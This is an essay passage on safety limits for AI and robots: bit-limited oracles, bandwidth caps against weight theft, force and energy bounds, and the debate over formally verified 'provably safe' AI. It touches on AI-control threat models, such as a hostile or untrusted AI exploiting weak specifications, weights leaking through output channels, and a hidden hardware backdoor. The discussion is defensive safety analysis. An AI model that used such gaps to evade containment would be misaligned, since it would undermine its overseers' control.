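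Other critics doubt that an oracle this restricted would be much use. In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei imagine one that may only write formal proofs of theorems that people give it. A separate program checks each proof, discards the text and reports only a 1 or a 0 to show whether the proof was valid. People could trust this result if the checker was secure. But Yudkowsky and alexei know of no way to prevent an AI catastrophe using only this ability, and other developers would continue to build less restricted systems. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes a similar box, whose output is one predetermined bit or nothing, and a commenter raised much the same doubt.

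This objection is strong against anyone who offers oracles as a solution for the whole world. It matters less to a developer who wants some safe work from a model they don't trust. The developer could ask which of 32 tested designs to build, provided that all 32 are acceptable and someone can measure the result. An answer of a few bits is far too short for most of what customers now pay for, such as long documents and working programs.

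### When a limit makes people careless

A limit that prevents one harm may lead people to relax their other safeguards. Sinha and colleagues credit soft materials with both reducing the consequences of a robot's mistakes and making people feel safer around it. But a parent who feels safe may leave a toddler alone with a soft robot that can still turn on the stove.

A simple calculation shows when this would cancel the benefit. Suppose a force limit prevents a share f of the injuries a household robot would otherwise cause, and people then supervise it less, which multiplies the remaining injuries by m. The total number of injuries rises if

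m(1 − f) > 1

If the limit prevents 60 percent of injuries, the remaining injuries must become more than 2.5 times as frequent before people are worse off. If it prevents only 20 percent, an increase of more than a quarter is enough. The calculation counts every injury equally, so it understates the harm if the limit mostly prevents bruises and the remaining harms include house fires. We don't know how much less carefully people would supervise such a robot.

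A safety measure can make people too confident. Hospitals kept using the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, after its manufacturer, AECL, assured them that modified switches had made it far safer. Similarly, a developer whose network link is too slow to send out the model's weights might give the model more passwords or vet its users less carefully, although the bandwidth cap doesn't protect against the risks of doing either.

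A limit can make people careless, but it can also make them more watchful. Anthropic's work on its outbound caps, for example, made it better at detecting intruders. So the risk of carelessness is a reason to describe a limit narrowly, not to give it up. A buyer who reads that a robot "cannot bruise an adult with its bare hands" has more reason to keep watching the stove than one who reads that it is "safe around children".

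## Can such a guarantee be proved?

A narrow guarantee is also easier to prove. Nobody can prove that a robot is "safe around children", because the phrase has no exact meaning. But two narrower claims, one about messages and one about energy, can each be proved in a few lines.

### How many messages fit into n bits

Suppose a sealed system sends out exactly n bits, one at each tick of a clock. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so the system can produce 2ⁿ different patterns. People outside see only the pattern, so they cannot tell apart two messages that have the same pattern. The system can therefore send at most 2ⁿ distinguishable messages, however intelligent the AI inside is.

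The number of possible patterns depends on both the exact number of bits and the fixed timing. If the system can stop early, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 patterns, counting every length from zero to n. If it can start at any of 1,024 moments, its choice of moment carries another 10 bits.

The same count limits what a thief can guess. Suppose a secret consists of k random bits, and n bits leak out. The thief makes one guess for each pattern, so at most 2ⁿ of the 2ᵏ possible secrets can lead to a correct guess. The chance of success is at most

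2ⁿ / 2ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 70 bits leak about a random 80-bit password, the thief's first guess has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

The bound limits the number of possible messages but does not measure how useful or dangerous they are. Model weights are not random bits, and a thief may already know much of the file. Someone with an earlier version might need only the changes. Rinberg and colleagues sent ten yes-or-no answers to a small model, and these also relied on what the model already had. With the questions included, the exchange may be hundreds of words long, but it is still one of only 1,024 possible exchanges.

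### How much energy a weak machine can deliver

An actuator is a part that moves a machine, such as a motor or a piston. If it pushes with at most force F while it moves through a distance d, it does at most F × d of work. Energy is conserved, so whatever the machine delivers to a person must come from that work or from energy it already held:

energy delivered ≤ F × d + stored energy

An arm that pushes with 17 newtons over half a metre adds at most 8.5 joules. If it is holding a 2-kilogram pan 0.8 metres above someone's foot, the pan's height adds 15.7 joules, for a total of about 24. Compressed air, stretched springs and parts already moving also add stored energy.

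The distance d has to include every push since the stored energy was last known, not just the final blow. Ten half-metre pushes of 17 newtons could build up 85 joules in a swinging weight, just as a parent can send a child high on a swing with many gentle pushes. A designer who wants a fixed bound therefore has to limit how much energy the machine can store.

Gears and levers can't exceed this bound, because they increase force only by shortening the distance. But a small amount of energy can still cause injury. The upper jaw breaks at about 660 newtons, and pushing that hard over 3 millimetres takes only about 2 joules. A robot therefore needs a limit on force as well as energy.

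### What the proofs take for granted

Both proofs are correct, but each depends on facts about the equipment that mathematics cannot establish.

| Assumption | For the message bound | For the energy bound |
|---|---|---|
| No other channel | Data leaves only through the counted link | No other motor, person or machine adds energy |
| Intact hardware | Nobody has replaced the transmitter or added one | The motor and gearbox are the ones engineers tested |
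| Correct measurement | The count includes every bit, and the timing is fixed | F is the true peak force, not the rated force |
| Known stored energy | Not needed | Engineers have counted springs, air, height and motion |

The chance that a bound fails is at most the sum of the chances that its assumptions are false. If an engineer is 99 percent sure of each of the four assumptions behind the energy bound, the bound could have up to a 4 percent chance of failing. The engineer might reduce that figure by inspecting the springs, but not by rechecking the algebra.

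The proof is still useful because it lets people concentrate on a short list of questions about hardware instead of having to consider everything an AI might try. Some of these questions are easy to test, such as what a motor's peak force is, but others are hard, such as whether a data centre has an unknown side channel.

### The case for provably safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. They rely on formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof that a program or design meets a precise requirement.

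Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proving such guarantees is the only way to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A proof may be very hard to find, but checking one is simple. They cite a checker for ordinary mathematics with only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI search for the proof, as long as they understood the requirement and trusted the checker, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement.

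They would extend this to physical equipment through "provably compliant hardware", which acts only after checking that the action meets its rules. Their examples include AI chips that work only in permitted places and chips that stop working when a steady supply of digital tokens runs out.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" starts its argument from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. The paper reasons that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is a good reason to distrust a system that has only passed its tests. But the theorem only shows that some system fitting the axioms would violate the property. The actual machine might be safe for a reason the axioms leave out. A proof may also exist but be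 too long for anyone to find.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or calculates a limit on the chance that it does not.

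A safety controller for a light robot arm shows how the parts fit together:

- World model: the motor can accelerate the hand by at most 8.5 metres per second every second, and the controller needs up to 10 milliseconds to cut the power.
- Specification: the hand never moves faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- Verifier: during the delay, the hand can gain at most 8.5 × 0.01 = 0.085 metres per second. A controller that cuts the power at 0.415 metres per second therefore meets the specification.

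The proof covers every possible sequence of commands, so it does not depend on what the AI wants or how it chooses its commands.

### Why a limiter is easier to verify than an AI

A limiter is the part that enforces the cap, such as a fuse, a clutch or a safety controller. It is easier to prove that a limiter works correctly than to prove the same of an AI model, because a limiter has few possible states and a short specification. A large model has perhaps a trillion weights, and nobody can write down a complete rule for what it should do.

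Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, such as a requirement that a drone stay within a safe region. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people might do with the advice. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the provable systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily.

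In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control of an advanced AI is unattainable, defining complete control as fully predicting the AI's actions and making it meet every safety requirement. A limiter can work without either. For example, a fuse melts above a set current even if no one predicted when the current would rise.

Sabelhaus and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a soft robot limb whose wires bend it as they heat up. A supervisor calculates the most power each wire can take without exceeding its temperature limit at the next step. It passes on the main controller's command unless the command exceeds that maximum, in which case it substitutes the maximum. Less power always means a lower temperature, so a wire that starts below the limit stays below it whatever the main controller commands.

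A simplified example shows the calculation. Suppose a wire's next temperature, in degrees Celsius, is

25 + 0.9 × (current temperature − 25) + 5 × power

With no power, the wire would cool from 70 degrees to 65.5. To keep it within a limit of 80 degrees, the supervisor may allow at most 2.9 units of power. But if the real wire heats up 20 percent more per unit of power than the formula predicts, the same power takes it to almost 83 degrees, which is over the limit. The proof is still valid, but only for a wire that behaves as the formula predicts.

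In tests on a real limb, the supervisor prevented overheating even when the limb pressed against an obstacle or a person. The proof assumes that engineers know how each wire heats and cools, that each wire has its own power input, and that the wires do not affect one another. The proof covers temperature rather than the force on a person, but the same method could cap any quantity that rises predictably with the power supplied.

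### The critics' case

A proof applies to a symbolic description of a machine, and someone still has to show that the description matches the real machine. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor was defective. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

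The speed proof for the robot arm has the same weakness, because its world model leaves out gravity. If nothing balances the arm's weight, a hand that drops 10 centimetres from rest reaches about 1.4 metres per second with the motor off, and the designer would not learn this from the proof.

Dickson also argues that the harms people fear most are too complicated to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless could require simulating years in the life of an entire human body. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The proof would also need measurements of a real person's body that do not exist. Dickson doubts that AI will solve these problems before it is far more capable than human experts.

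Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would have to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It might contain a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a proof about a real-world AI might lose relevance when physicists revise their theories. This is a remote concern for a motor or a cable, since new physics is unlikely to change how much work 17 newtons can do over half a metre. An overlooked spring is far more likely to undermine the guarantee. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

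### The replies

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that it attacks broader claims than the proposals make. The commenter argues that one can prove a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens without simulating a human body. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise expect large benefits from requirements that are easy to specify, such as keeping out anyone without a valid password.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general complaint about models that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world. A world model at least states them openly, so that other people can look for mistakes. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

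(1 − ε)ⁿ

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. A controller that makes 1,000 decisions a second takes a million steps in about 17 minutes. If ε, the maximum probability of failure at each step, is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for that long is only 37 percent. A fixed physical limit is less exposed to this problem, because a motor that starts out too weak to injure someone will normally still be too weak after a million steps.

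Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but it also fits Dickson's view, because engineers made bridges much safer with calculations, safety margins and inspections, without proving that any particular bridge would stand.

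For limiters, the replies answer much of the criticism. A proof that an arm cannot push with more than 17 newtons needs no definition of harm and no model of a human body. The evidence that 17 newtons is harmless comes separately, from tests on volunteers. The objection about inspection still applies in full, and Tegmark and Omohundro list closely related problems as unsolved. They call for better ways to describe hardware formally, prove that sensors are accurate and detect every physically possible form of tampering. They cite a chip with a hidden capacitor that gradually charges when the chip runs a rare instruction, and that opens a backdoor once it is charged. A proof based on the chip's official design would not cover the capacitor.

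### How AI has made proofs cheaper

The best-known verified program is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a safety controller with 2,000 lines of code would take nearly five person-years to verify.

AI models can now do much of this work. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that proofs suit them well because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude had written largely on its own in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

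In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The properties are narrow. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

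These proofs cover compiled code, the instructions that a chip runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes one that covers a whole program running on the type of processor found in most PCs and servers. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into those instructions, can introduce errors. A proof about a limiter's compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, though people still have to trust the mathematical description of the processor.

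As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but critics such as Dickson agree on this point. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project that uncovered a real bug, but where a mistake in the trusted definitions made one theorem weaker than intended. The checker could not detect the mistake because the weaker theorem was true. Claude proved the stronger version anyway. A hostile AI might not, so people should write, or at least carefully review, the specification of any device meant to contain it.

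### Robot controllers remain harder

Robot controllers have not benefited as much, because their guarantees depend on contact with people. Pagliarani and colleagues describe recent work that turns force limits into rules a controller must obey. They measure the safety margin as

1 − force / permitted force

A push of 120 newtons against a limit of 140 has a margin of about 0.14, and a negative margin means the robot has exceeded the limit. The controller has to predict this margin before the robot moves, so an error about where the person is or how they will move can make a dangerous action look safe. Pagliarani and colleagues note that the guarantees also depend on the computer's speed and whether the motors can respond strongly enough. They suggest checking the predictions in trials, which gives statistical evidence rather than proof.

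*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes that a robot's AI hand over control to a "verified fallback controller" when the robot's safety margin becomes too small. The paper presents a concept and contains no proof about such a controller. Learned models estimate the margin in this design, so their errors could delay the handover.

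### What a proof would add to a safety controller

A separate safety controller that only monitors speed and cuts the power is a much better candidate for proof. Its program can be short, and proving that it sends the "off" signal whenever the measured speed is too high doesn't require predicting how a person will move. Cheaper proofs could make this level of checking affordable for household robots and for devices that count outgoing data.

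The Therac-25 radiation machine shows what such a proof could catch. In the Yakima accident, a counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass and made the program skip a safety check. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, but a proof has to cover every value of the counter. An attempt to prove that the program always made the check before firing would have failed and exposed the error.

In the Tyler accidents, the beam saturated the sensors, so the console displayed an underdose. A program can respond correctly to every sensor reading and still report the wrong dose. A proof would have helped only if its model had included how the sensors behave in an intense beam.

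Verifying firmware removes errors in the program, but it doesn't stop a relay from sticking shut or a technician from installing different firmware. A controller's reliability rating mainly covers random faults in its parts, so a buyer would want both verified firmware and a good rating. Verification also can't show that the chosen speed is harmless or that the robot won't turn on the stove.

If a motor is too weak to injure anyone, there is no need to verify its firmware. Easier proofs are therefore most useful for machines that need dangerous strength to do their work and must rely on a controller to limit it.
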